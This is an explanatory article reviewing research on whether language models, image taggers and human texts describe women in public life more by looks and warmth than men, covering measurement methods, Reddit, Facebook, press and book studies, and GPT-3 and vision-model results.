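# Appearance and warmth words in language models' descriptions of women in public life

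## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, so it can also write text. Researchers have studied how models from 2019 onward describe public figures, meaning real, named people with a public role, such as politicians, chief executives, athletes and artists. In several of these studies, researchers report that descriptions of women focus more on looks, family and friendliness than descriptions of comparable men.

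The claim has four parts, and a study can settle one and leave the rest open. The first two are that language models use appearance words, such as "beautiful" or "blonde", and warmth words, such as "sweet" or "empathetic", more often for women. The third is that they use competence words, such as "knowledgeable", "decisive" and other terms for ability, drive or leadership, more often for men. The fourth is that the pattern recurs across languages and across model families (a family is a group of related models from one developer). Counting "beautiful" does not show how often a model uses "decisive", and a finding about one model in English is weak evidence about a competitor's model in Finnish. Some studies in this area count none of these words and record only which gender or name a model attaches to a job.

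### How a model comes to favor a word

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next or fill a gap, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. Over billions of sentences, the probabilities come to follow the patterns in the text. If writers put "elegant" beside women's names more often than beside men's, a woman's name will raise the probability of "elegant" without anyone having to program that association.

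*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) shows such a shift in Apertus-8B-Base, a model without chat training. The prompt was a sentence about someone who has just received a degree and "wants to become a", with common female or male names as the subject. After female names, much of the probability went to caring, assisting and teaching jobs, especially "nurse" and "teacher", while after male names it went to professional, athletic and executive jobs. Several major professions were about equally likely after female and male names, but the word "professional" split 68.6 to 31.4 percent in favor of male names. The test covered jobs rather than appearance, but the model assigns probabilities to adjectives in the same way.

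A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, fills in a blanked-out word using the words on both sides of it, and does not write free text. These models are old, but researchers still use them as measuring tools. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) uses BERT to measure television coverage. Researchers trained it further on CNN and Fox News captions from segments that showed a single congresswoman on screen, then had it complete "Women are" followed by a blank. The top words, compared with those from a version based on Google News, included "terrified" and "forgotten".

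A chat model starts as a next-word predictor, or base model, which its developers then train to answer questions and follow instructions. This later training can change gender differences in the model's output. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one open model, OLMo 3, through three such stages: training on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on tasks with checkable results. At each stage the model wrote short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt left gender open, the odds that the worker was a woman rose to 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage, 2.77 after the second and 3.14 after the third. The model was still least likely to make the worker a woman in male-dominated jobs. The study covers one small model and measures assumed gender and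 tone, not looks, but it is a good reason to test a chat model directly rather than assume that results from a masked or base model apply to it.

### Warmth, competence and looks

The division into warmth and competence comes from social psychology. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argue that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know whether the others mean well and whether they can act on their intentions. Warmth is the judgment about intent, and competence is the judgment about ability. Their stereotype content model predicts that many groups score high on one and low on the other. Housewives, for example, are stereotyped as warm but not competent, and career women as the reverse. Fiske and colleagues also argue that praise on one dimension does not contradict prejudice, and that calling a subordinate group kind can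 help keep it subordinate.

So "sweet" may be a sincere compliment and still form part of a bias. It may also take up space that could be used to describe a woman's work. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, had ChatGPT list characteristics that American culture associates with various social groups. The difference in how warm the women's and men's traits were narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), but more of the women's traits were about warmth. A senator's profile could praise her with four adjectives about her kindness and one about her work, and the reader would learn little about her as a senator.

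Some evidence suggests that warmth words matter to readers. In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) analyzed 624 real letters for applicants to junior posts in a psychology department. The letters for women used more warmth words, termed "communal" in the study, even after adjustment for publications, honors and teaching. Six professors then rated letters without names or gender markers, and gave lower ratings to those with more communal wording. This evidence is limited because the professors were not hiring anyone, the applicant's gender itself did not predict the ratings, and communal adjectives made up only 0.69 percent of an average letter.

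"Competence" can also cover both ability and drive. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with about 30,000 respondents. Over that period, people increasingly saw women and men as equally competent, in the sense of intelligent or creative. Men's advantage in agency, which covers traits like ambition and courage, did not change, and women's advantage in communion grew. A word list that mixes "intelligent" with "ambitious" could therefore hide a real gap by averaging the two. Agency is probably the more important one to measure for politicians and executives, because most leadership roles call for more agency than communion, as Eagly points out in Northwestern University's account of the research.

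Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, sorted the characteristics that three models listed for 87 social groups and found that appearance formed its own category, separate from warmth and competence. A count of warmth words therefore cannot substitute for a count of appearance words. Appearance accounted for 6.6 percent of ChatGPT's associations, compared with 8.0 percent in an earlier survey of people. These figures pool all 87 groups, so they don't show whether the models associate women with appearance more than they do other groups.

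### Counting the words

In many languages, an adjective changes with the gender of the person it describes. French uses "belle" for a woman and "beau" for a man, so a raw count would find "belle" only with women because of French grammar. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) therefore reduces every word to its lemma, the dictionary form, before comparing genders.

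The comparison itself often takes the form of an odds ratio. Take an invented case. A model writes 1,000 descriptions of women and 1,000 of men, and "elegant" appears in 40 of the women's and 10 of the men's. The odds of the word are 40 to 960 for women and 10 to 990 for men:

(40 / 960) ÷ (10 / 990) ≈ 4.1

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so 4.1 is a strong tilt. But only 4 percent of the women's descriptions contain the word, three percentage points more than the men's. If "elegant" appeared in 400 of the women's descriptions and 139 of the men's, the odds ratio would again be about 4.1, but the word would be in two of every five descriptions of women. The odds ratio measures how unevenly a word is used, so the word's frequency is also needed to show how much of the text is affected. Frequency alone would make a rare word look harmless even if dozens of such words leaned the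 same way.

Small counts can also make the ratio misleading. A word that appears in descriptions of four women and one man has a ratio of about 4, based on only five texts. This matters because researchers often use the ratio to rank words. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), for example, extracts the ten most male and ten most female adjectives from messages that models wrote for each audience. Such a list shows the most lopsided words, which may not be common.

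Studies also differ in how they calculate the ratio. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides the men's odds by the women's, so a high number marks a word used more for men. Inverting the ratio in the invented example changes it from 4.1 to 0.24. The paper also counts an adjective against all other adjectives instead of counting texts with and without it. Other studies use an association score such as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive when a word occurs with one gender more often than chance would predict.

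### Four test designs

Stańczak and colleagues put a blank next to a politician's name and collect the words to which a model gives the highest probability. They avoid full sentences because the wording can tilt the answer. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and with one of them, *estar*, "Obama is good" means that Obama is good-looking, so a sentence with *estar* would be a poor prompt for a study of appearance words. The method can cover a very large number of people, and it picks up associations that might never appear in a chat model's polite replies. But it yields single words without context. It also assumes that the model has learned something about the person. They argue that it has, since everyone on their list has a Wikipedia page and nearly all their models trained on Wikipedia. That assumption seems safe for a prime minister but less safe for an obscure deputy.

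**Open questions about real people.** Researchers ask a chat model to describe a senator or write a singer's biography, then count the words it uses. Of the four designs, this is the closest to what users do, and it tests the claim about public figures directly. But the results for women and men are hard to compare, because women and men in public life differ in office, age, party and fame, and in what others have already written about them. If more of the men have run defense ministries, for example, a model may describe men as "tough" more often because of the office rather than their gender.

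Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, show how much matching can matter in text written by people. Across their 444,045 biographies, "season", "League" and "club" were among the words most typical of men, because Wikipedia covers more male athletes than female ones. The researchers then paired each woman's article with the man's article that shared the most informative categories, such as occupation and nationality. After matching, words like "himself" and "wife" replaced the sports terms at the top of the list. Matching can even reverse a result. Articles about Asian Americans were longer than the comparison articles before matching and shorter after it.

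Matching is impossible, however, when a woman has no male counterpart, as with the first woman to hold an office. Fame is especially hard to match. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022) draws on a collection of Reddit comments in which 7.2 million discuss a single male politician and just under 1 million discuss a single female one. Donald Trump alone appears in 3.2 million comments, so an average over "male politicians" in text like this largely reflects how people write about him.

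Matched pairs of prompts about invented people remove this difficulty. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the person's gender. Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for reference letters for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at UCLA, and Joseph, a male student of the same age there. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the community and Joseph as a "natural leader". The same prompt gives a different letter each time, so one pair proves little. But a steady difference over many pairs must come from the gender cue or from something else the names suggest, such as class or ethnicity.

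The instructions around the pair also matter. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which measures agency rather than appearance, a model wrote 400 essays per gender under each set of instructions. With neutral instructions, 61.0 percent of sentences about men and 59.1 percent of sentences about women were agentic. With deliberately biased instructions, the figures were 63.1 and 28.8 percent. A null result under one set of instructions therefore does not guarantee a null result under another.

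*Neutrality Bites* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that GPT-3, a 2020 model, described female characters in its stories mainly by their appearance and associated male ones with power. A test based on stories cannot show how a model describes someone with a public record, such as a head of government, because a fictional character has no voting record or career for the model to draw on.

**Forced choice between "he" and "she".** The last design instead starts with a description and tests which gender the model associates with it. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) takes a sentence such as "I am emotional", adds "he said" or "she said", and compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two versions. Models often favor the masculine form whatever the sentence, so the useful measure is how much that preference shifts between stereotypically male and stereotypically female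 sentences. The test needs no free text and no judgment about which words count as warm, and it adapts well to many languages.

But the probability of "she" given "elegant" can be high even when the probability of "elegant" given a woman is low. In the invented example, 40 of the 50 descriptions with "elegant" are of women, so guessing "she" would be right four times in five, although only 4 percent of the women's descriptions use the word. Rowe and colleagues themselves note that tests of this type do not predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use.

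### The human baseline

None of the four designs alone can show whether a model has added anything to what people already write. That requires a human baseline, which is text by people about the same persons. If human biographers used "elegant" in 20 of 1,000 descriptions of women and 10 of 1,000 of men, their odds ratio would be about 2, and the model's 4.1 would count as amplification, a larger gender difference in the model's text than in the human text. If the biographers' figures were 40 and 10, the model would only be reproducing their gender difference. This could still be harmful, since the baseline may itself be biased.

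Invented people have no existing biographies, so a human baseline for them requires volunteers to write from the same prompts. Wan and colleagues use the word "amplification" for a comparison that includes no human text, between the passages a model made up and the full letter around them. This comparison can show whether the made-up passages are more skewed than the rest of the letter, but not whether a human referee would have written a fairer one.

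## How people write about women in politics

Language models learn from online discussion, journalism and books, and people describe women differently from men in all three. The most detailed evidence on politicians comes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. Marjanovic and colleagues collected about 10.5 million comments posted in 24 subreddits between July 2018 and December 2019. The comments mention 16,135 men and 3,742 women. Most concern American politicians, and 71 percent come from one subreddit, r/politics.

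The researchers looked for bias in how much people write about women, which other politicians they mention alongside them, what they call them, how positively they write and which descriptive words they choose. They used software to identify which politician each comment was about. In a hand-checked sample, it identified the right woman only half the time, and the researchers estimate that their data include about 31 percent of the discussion of women on these forums. If the missing comments differ from the rest, for example because they use nicknames, the results will be somewhat inaccurate.

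### Attention, names and tone on Reddit

Women politicians received about as much attention on Reddit as men, relative to their numbers. Women account for only 16 percent of mentions, but users discussed 6.5 percent of the women politicians listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and 6.2 percent of the men. The number of comments per politician followed nearly the same distribution for both. Comments about women were about six words shorter, a difference the researchers call negligible.

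The researchers also tested whether women appear mainly as lone figures among men, by comparing the politicians named together in Reddit comments with 100,000 random reshufflings. Among comments naming several politicians, those that mentioned a woman mentioned 1.38 men on average, while those that mentioned a man mentioned 1.11 other men. Women were mentioned alongside both men and other women more often than chance would predict, so Reddit users do not ignore women politicians, even if they treat them differently in other ways.

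Users called male politicians by surname alone in 69.7 percent of mentions and female politicians in 21.9 percent. They used the first name alone for women in 25.1 percent of mentions and for men in 2.1 percent, an odds ratio of about 15. The most common form for women was the full name, at 41.1 percent. Marjanovic and colleagues think the use of first names for women may reflect a lack of respect.

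Some of the gap probably has other causes. "Hillary" distinguishes Clinton from her husband, and the analysis put "Bernie", for Bernard Sanders, in a category for nicknames and misspellings, so it did not count as a first name. The analysis also weights every mention equally, so a few famous women could account for much of the result. The gap does vary with politics. The odds ratio for first names was 8.5 in left-leaning forums, 17.4 in right-leaning ones and 18.8 in r/the_Donald, a far-right forum that Reddit later banned.

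To measure sentiment, the researchers used a list of over 20,000 English words rated from 0 to 1 for pleasantness and power. Comments about women averaged 0.314 for pleasantness and 0.285 for power, while comments about men averaged 0.325 and 0.300. Both differences are tiny compared with the spread between comments (0.05 and 0.08 standard deviations). A separate program labeled whole comments as positive or negative. Overall, comments about men were slightly more likely to be labeled positive, but in left-leaning forums, comments about women were slightly more likely to be. These measures cover everything in a comment, including remarks about policy, so they could easily miss a difference in the few words that describe the politician.

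### Which words Reddit users choose

The fifth analysis isolates those descriptive words. It uses a version of pointwise mutual information, the association score from the previous section, that counts politicians instead of occurrences:

score = ln (share of women among the politicians described with the word ÷ share of women among all politicians in the data)

A plain word count had put "Somalian" and "Cherokee" among the ten words most associated with women. Those words reflect discussion of Ilhan Omar, who was born in Somalia, and Elizabeth Warren, whose claims of Cherokee heritage drew criticism. When each politician counts only once per word, both words drop out of the top ten. That list includes "pantsuit", "facelift" and "brunette", along with "chairwoman", which is female by definition.

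"Pantsuit" scores 1.41, so women are about four times as common among the politicians described with it as in the data overall. A word used for ten women and three men would get the same score, as would one used for twenty women and six men. The list may therefore rest on quite small numbers of politicians, even though the dataset is huge. The men's scores are much lower, with a maximum of 0.17 for "bloke", mostly because men make up 81 percent of the politicians. At that share, a word used only for men could score no more than 0.21.

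Two volunteers then sorted the 100 most skewed words for each gender into categories:

| Category | Words on the women's list | Words on the men's list |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 19 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0 |
| Family and relationships | 6 | 0 |
| Personal attributes, such as "intelligent" or "rude" | 18 | 13 |
| Profession and political belief | 7 | 20 |

The gap in body words is large, but the table covers only the extremes of the vocabulary, so it does not show that 19 percent of what Reddit users write about women concerns their bodies. The study gives no overall figure. The difference in personal attributes is not statistically significant. Few words on either list are positive, and the body words for women are mostly negative or neutral.

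In the women's list of top 50 words, the odds that a word was about the body were eight times as high in r/the_Donald as in left-leaning forums. The general pattern held after the researchers removed every comment about Donald Trump. However, they did not match women and men by age or office, so some of the differences could come from the jobs those women and men hold.

### Replies on Facebook

Facebook users link women in politics to looks, but also to competence and leadership. *A Leader and a Lady* (Andrich and Domahidi, 2023) analyzed 13.9 million comments on posts by 402 members of the U.S. Congress. The 516 politicians it scored, 103 of them women, included cabinet members and presidential candidates mentioned in the comments.

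The researchers used word embedding, which gives each word a position in an abstract space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. They treated each politician's name as a word and measured how close it was to several lists of trait words, on a scale from −1 to 1. They took the initial trait words from earlier experiments on political stereotypes, then added similar words from Twitter data that at least 65 percent of a panel of 20 native speakers considered interchangeable with the originals.

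| Trait words | Average for women | Average for men |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine appearance | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| Masculine appearance | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Feminine personality | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Empathy | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| Competence | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Leadership | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Integrity | 0.219 | 0.215 |

After accounting for party, all the differences in the table remained significant except those for masculine appearance and integrity. Andrich and Domahidi call the differences small, and gender and party together explain only about 5 percent of the variation in the feminine appearance score. Still, the gap in that score is roughly half a standard deviation, which is not trivial compared with the usual differences between politicians. Party sometimes mattered more than gender. For example, being a Democrat raised the empathy score by 0.028, while being a woman raised it by 0.015.

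It is less clear what these scores measure. Men's names were also closer to the feminine appearance words than to the masculine ones. The researchers attribute this to people using words like "beautiful" and "adorable" about many things, so a comment about a beautiful speech could raise a senator's score for looks. The method also does not separate praise from criticism. "She is not competent" puts a woman's name near "competent", just as a compliment would. The results for competence and leadership therefore show that users raise these subjects slightly more when writing about women, but may not show that users think better of women.

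The pattern also changed for two presidential candidates, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Trump scored higher than Clinton on leadership (0.215 against 0.195), competence (0.180 against 0.158) and even empathy (0.145 against 0.129). This is one pair of candidates, both unusual, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a result for ordinary members of Congress to presidential candidates.

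### Press coverage

Journalists write more about the appearance of women in politics than about that of men, despite having editors and professional norms. *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* (Van der Pas and Aaldering, 2020) reviews 90 studies of newspaper and television coverage, which together include over 750,000 stories. It reports this gap and also finds that journalists write more about women's families and mention their gender more often. The individual studies do not all agree, but the overall pattern is clear.

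Van der Pas and Aaldering's review is good evidence that the appearance gap exists and recurs, but it doesn't show whether journalists mention women's looks 10 percent more often than men's or three times as often. For appearance, the researchers recorded only whether each study found more coverage for women, more for men or no difference. They calculated an average effect only for visibility, meaning the amount of coverage a politician gets. Women trailed men in visibility by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, but by about 17 points in countries with proportional representation.

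It is also hard to say how much of the gap comes from journalists, because few of the studies took account of how politicians present themselves. If a candidate talks about her children in her campaign, a reporter who writes about them may be following her lead. 60 of the 90 studies come from the United States or Canada, so the results are weaker evidence about other countries.

The evidence is more mixed on character than on looks. About as many studies found no difference as found that journalists described women as having stereotypically feminine traits and men as having masculine ones. Van der Pas and Aaldering conclude there may be a weak bias. They also think men probably get more coverage of their leadership traits, although the findings conflict.

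Timing may explain some of the conflict. In *Political Leadership in the Media*, Aaldering and Van der Pas analyzed all Dutch national newspapers from September 2006 to September 2012 and found that they covered men's leadership traits more than women's in routine periods but not during campaigns. Of the 90 studies in the review, 73 looked only at campaigns, so it could understate a gap that exists outside them.

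About equal numbers of the reviewed studies found more favorable coverage of men, more favorable coverage of women, and no difference in tone. Averages can also hide differences among women. *New publication in the International Journal of Press/Politics* (TU Ilmenau, 2025) describes a later study by Andrich of nearly 900,000 American news articles, which found that some women received more negative coverage than men, depending on the women's party and how visible they were.

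### When warmth coverage is criticism

In *Mayor Pete is Smart and Elizabeth Warren is Unlikable*, Conroy, Cassese and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at warmth and competence, though not at appearance. They used software to find adjectives attached to a candidate in 34,530 articles about the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, from January 2019 to January 2020. People then checked the results and removed a quarter of them, leaving 4,735 mentions of a warmth or competence trait, each marked as positive or negative.

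Competence accounted for 70.5 percent of all mentions. Warmth made up a slightly larger share of mentions for women than for men, as the stereotype predicts, but 53.7 percent of the mentions of women's warmth were negative, compared with 43.1 percent for men. Journalists often raised a woman's warmth to question it, and "likable" was one of the words most typical of coverage of women. Mentions of women's competence were positive 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for men. "Tough" and "strong" were more typical of coverage of women, while "emotional" was more typical of coverage of men.

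Only six women ran, so individual candidates strongly affect these averages. Warren's warmth mentions were 65 percent negative, compared with 50 percent for Kamala Harris and 19 percent for Amy Klobuchar. The men's lower competence figure is partly due to Joe Biden, whose competence mentions were 46 percent negative, largely because many articles repeated Trump's descriptions of him as "sleepy" and "weak". Competence mentions were negative more often for women of color (31.0 percent) than for white women (18.6 percent).

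If a test of a language model counts "likable" and "unlikable" in the same warmth category, it won't separate compliments from attacks. But counting only compliments would miss most of what the press wrote about Warren's personality.

### Three and a half million books

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues collected about 37 million adjective-noun pairs from 3.5 million English-language books containing 11 billion words. They compared the adjectives attached to female words, such as "woman", "queen", "actress" and "she", with those attached to the male equivalents. They did not study named people.

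A statistical model of the language in a set of books estimates how far a noun's gender raises an adjective above its usual frequency, separately for positive, negative and neutral uses. The study took the 200 adjectives most skewed towards each gender in each of these three groups and sorted them by meaning with an existing dictionary. Adjectives for women were significantly more often about the body and emotions. Typical positive words were "beautiful", "lovely" and "chaste" for women, and "righteous", "rational" and "brave" for men. The women's list also includes "sweet", "gentle" and "kindly", so these books link women to warmth as well as looks.

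Maryland Today's *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Rational*, a university news article about the research, reports that positive and neutral adjectives about the body and appearance are about twice as common for women. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a simple ratio. The figure probably describes the 200-word lists rather than all the adjectives in the books, because the researchers compared those lists by meaning. Overall sentiment barely differed, and the only significant result was that adjectives for men were more often neutral.

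These books date from 1900 to 2008 and include both novels and nonfiction. The researchers pooled all the years and genres, so their results do not show how descriptions changed over time or differed between fiction and nonfiction. A word like "chaste" may reflect old fiction more than the way people describe senators. But a language model learns the word "she" from more than political news, so general associations like these could still affect what it writes about a politician.

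### What a model that only copied would write

A model trained on these texts would learn to mention women's looks more often than men's. Every study here that measured mentions of looks supports this, although only the Reddit, Facebook and press studies concern politicians. The model would also learn to mention women's families more often, at least from Reddit and the press. A model that does both may only be repeating patterns in its training text.

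The kind of appearance words a model uses should depend on which texts it imitates. In books the typical words are compliments, while on Reddit they include "facelift". A polite request for a senator's biography probably leads a chat model toward the style of an encyclopedia or newspaper, so the biography should contain few Reddit-style insults. It may also use first names alone less often, since Wikipedia has its own naming patterns.

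Warmth is harder to predict. Facebook comments link women more strongly to empathy, and the books link them to sweetness, but the press in 2020 questioned women's warmth more often than it praised it. A model that regularly called women candidates warm and kind would differ from that coverage. The pattern might come from general writing about women, or from the model's later training as a chat model.

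The sources differ most on competence. On Reddit, words about profession and belief lean toward men. On Facebook, competence and leadership words lean slightly toward women, and coverage of the 2020 primary was more favorable about women's competence than men's. Some of this difference comes from how the studies define their categories. In the Reddit study, Marjanovic and colleagues count job words such as "speaker" under "profession" but count "intelligent" as a personal attribute, a category in which they found no significant gender difference. Their result therefore does not show that Reddit users consider women less able. The Dutch newspapers show an advantage for men in leadership traits, but only outside campaigns. Together, these texts give no firm reason to expect a model that copies them to use fewer competence words for women.

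The age of a model's training text could matter as well. *Looks Like a Leader*, a study of American voters, found that stereotypes of women politicians became more positive over ten years and moved closer to the traits people want in leaders. A model that learned mostly from older writing could reproduce a stereotype that voters have partly given up.

To test for amplification, a researcher would have to apply the same word list and method to both the model's text and the human text. None of these numbers can serve directly as the human baseline, because a list with 19 body words, a similarity of 0.185 and a twofold difference in books are on different scales and describe different people.

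## GPT-3's adjectives and image labels for members of Congress in 2020

In 2020, two teams published early tests of how AI systems describe women and men. One tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the other tested image-tagging services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The companies have since replaced or changed these systems, but the results are still useful because the GPT-3 test gives counts for individual words and the image study compares women and men who hold the same office.

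### "She was very"

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3, a base model, openings such as "She was very", "He was very", "She would be described as" and "He would be described as". The model wrote 800 short continuations of each. Software picked out the adjectives and adverbs, and the researchers looked for the words that leaned most heavily toward one pronoun. These were the top ten for each, with the number of times the word occurred with that pronoun:

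| Skewed toward "she" | Count | Skewed toward "he" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 158 | personable | 22 |
| gorgeous | 28 | large | 16 |
| optimistic | 12 | mostly | 15 |
| bubbly | 12 | lazy | 14 |
| naughty | 12 | fantastic | 13 |
| easy-going | 12 | eccentric | 13 |
| petite | 10 | protect | 10 |
| tight | 10 | jolly | 10 |
| pregnant | 10 | stable | 9 |
| sucked | 8 | survive | 7 |

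Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 described women more often with words about looks, and men with a wider range of adjectives. Much of the evidence comes from the word "beautiful". The average descriptive word occurred 23.9 times with "she" and 17.5 times with "he". Of the words listed, only "beautiful" and "gorgeous" for "she" and "personable" for "he" exceeded these averages, so most were fairly rare.

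GPT-3 wrote at least 1,600 continuations about "she", so "beautiful", though common, appeared in at most about one in ten of them. The table does not give the word's frequency with "he", so readers cannot calculate an odds ratio from it.

The lists provide little evidence about warmth, since both include warm words, such as "bubbly" and "easy-going" for women and "personable" and "jolly" for men. Neither list has a clear competence word. The software also seems to have made some mistakes, because the lists include "protect", "survive" and "sucked", which are normally verbs.

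A separate test in the same work does concern competence, although it starts from the description and looks at which gender follows. The researchers gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of a female word and a male word coming next. A male word was more likely for 83 percent of the occupations, and "legislator" was among those that leaned heavily male. The researchers then added an adjective and averaged this score over all the jobs:

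score = log (probability of a female word ÷ probability of a male word)

The average was −1.11 for the plain sentence, −2.14 when "competent" was added (as in "The competent detective was a"), and −1.15 when "incompetent" was added. If these are natural logarithms, a male word was typically about 3 times as likely as a female one in the plain version and 8.5 times as likely with "competent", while "incompetent" made almost no difference. GPT-3 therefore associated competence at work with men, but this does not show that it would have used fewer competence words to describe a particular woman.

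None of these prompts names a real person. "She was very" could begin a sentence about a character in a novel, and GPT-3's training text probably contained many such sentences. "Beautiful" was also one of the typical positive words for women in the 3.5 million books that Hoyle and colleagues studied. The test has no human baseline, so GPT-3 may have reproduced a pattern in its training text or exaggerated it. Brown and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

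### Labels for congressional portraits

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran the official portraits of members of the 115th U.S. Congress (2017 to 2019) through Google Cloud Vision, an image tagger. An image tagger takes a photograph and returns a few labels, such as "hairstyle" or "official", each with a confidence score. It is not a language model and doesn't write sentences, but the study is relevant here because the labels were produced for real women in office.

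These portraits avoid much of the matching problem that affects studies of public figures, because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background. Fame should also matter little, because the tagger receives the picture but not the person's name. For the same reason, the study can't show how a system would use what it has learned about a particular politician.

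Three of the researchers sorted the labels into categories. After adjusting for age, party and whether the member was white, they estimated that a woman's portrait received 5.3 labels about physical traits and the body, compared with 1.8 for a man's. Women received 3 labels about occupation and men 4.7. Men also received more labels about clothing, which was a separate category, so counting clothing as part of appearance would narrow the threefold gap in body labels.

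For example, Google's tagger labeled Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair", and Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". "Television presenter" was the only occupation the tagger assigned more often to women. It also labeled some congresswomen "girl", while it used "gentleman" for men.

Differences in the photographs explain some labels, since no congressman in the portraits had long hair and no congresswoman wore a necktie. But more than half of the women received the label "hairstyle", compared with a tiny percentage of the men, even though women were only about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair.

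The tagger applied "smile," the label closest to a warmth word, to more than 90 percent of the women and fewer than 25 percent of the men. The researchers counted 91 percent of the women and 86 percent of the men as smiling. Schwemmer and colleagues advise against using this label to measure bias because people disagree about what counts as a smile. That disagreement is reason to distrust the exact figures, but borderline smiles would have to be very common among the men to explain such a large gap.

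Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers produced similar patterns for the same portraits. Amazon's labeled men "attorney" and "executive" and women "teen" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's was less accurate overall and applied the labels "cake" and "kitchen" to some women's portraits that contained neither.

### What the human check shows

To find out whether Google's labels were accurate, the researchers paid online workers to check a sample of 9,250 images from 198,170 that members of Congress had posted on Twitter. Each worker saw an image with five possible labels. Google's tagger had assigned some of them to that image, and the researchers had drawn the rest at random from the tagger's labels for other images. At least three people checked each image. They usually selected Google's labels and rejected the random ones, and they were more likely to agree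 with labels that had high confidence scores.

So a correct label can still be part of a bias. A congresswoman may have brown hair and be a businessperson, but a tagger that returns only a few labels leaves out most of what is true about her. If it regularly returns hair labels for women and business labels for men, an accuracy test will not detect the problem.

The check has two limits. It covered pictures from Twitter, while the 5.3 and 1.8 figures come from the portraits. The workers also approved or rejected labels from a list rather than writing their own, so they did not provide a human baseline. People asked to describe the same portraits in five words might also have mentioned women's hair more often than men's. Schwemmer and colleagues say that image recognition systems "mimic and even amplify real-world bias", but their strongest evidence comes from comparing labels with what is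 visible in the photographs, such as hair and smiles, not with human descriptions.

The study also shows how a biased tool can mislead other researchers. The image tagger applied the label "girl" to about 5 percent of the images that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5 percent of those that congressmen tweeted. Many of the tweets from congresswomen that got this label may show the politician herself, since the tagger had already labeled adult congresswomen "girl" in their official portraits. A researcher unaware of this could conclude that congresswomen post more pictures of children.

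### From labels to captions

Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image tagger in 2020. Multimodal chat models, which accept pictures as well as text, can now write a whole paragraph about a photograph. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used such models to caption photographs of politicians and compared the words for women and men. Raj, Wei and colleagues note in *VIGNETTE* that bias research on these models often concentrates on portraits and on links between gender and jobs.

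*Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026), the closest study of politicians, tested whether a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify leading candidates in Instagram images from Germany's 2021 election campaign. The model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong identifications. A model that recognizes a politician could draw on what it has learned about her when it writes a caption, which a simple image tagger could not do. The study did not examine which words GPT-4o would use to describe the candidates.

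Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2025), in *How LLMs See People*, collected descriptions of celebrity photographs, 300 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. "Hair" was the most frequent descriptive word in Qwen's output, followed by "posture" and "body", as expected from a prompt that asked for a detailed description of the face, body and clothing. Both models were told to avoid subjective judgments, but Llama's descriptions focused more on gender than Qwen's, and one said that a woman's demeanor "exudes confidence and poise". A caption request without that instruction might produce more language of this kind, or less about the body.

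Evidence on competence from image-and-text models weighs against the claim. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tested 22 open models and found that they tended to attribute more skills and positive personality traits to women than to men, and associated negative traits with men. Such models can also have other kinds of bias. *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that four models wrote more uniform stories about women's faces than about men's. Neither result is about looks or people in public office.

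Many newer models avoid naming a person's gender when the picture does not make it clear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four open models pictures of faceless or obscured workers. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always gave a gender-neutral description. When the researchers made the models choose between male and female, the models usually chose male, even for jobs that mostly women do. For hairdressers, they chose male 88 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model.

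Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with lists of male and female words. For some jobs, such as babysitter, the representations were closer to the female words even though the models answered "male". The exact scores are uncertain because a second method of reading the representations agreed only moderately with the first (a correlation of 0.52). There is firmer support for the general finding that a model can give a picture a neutral caption and still associate it with a gender.

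### Physical descriptions without a gender word

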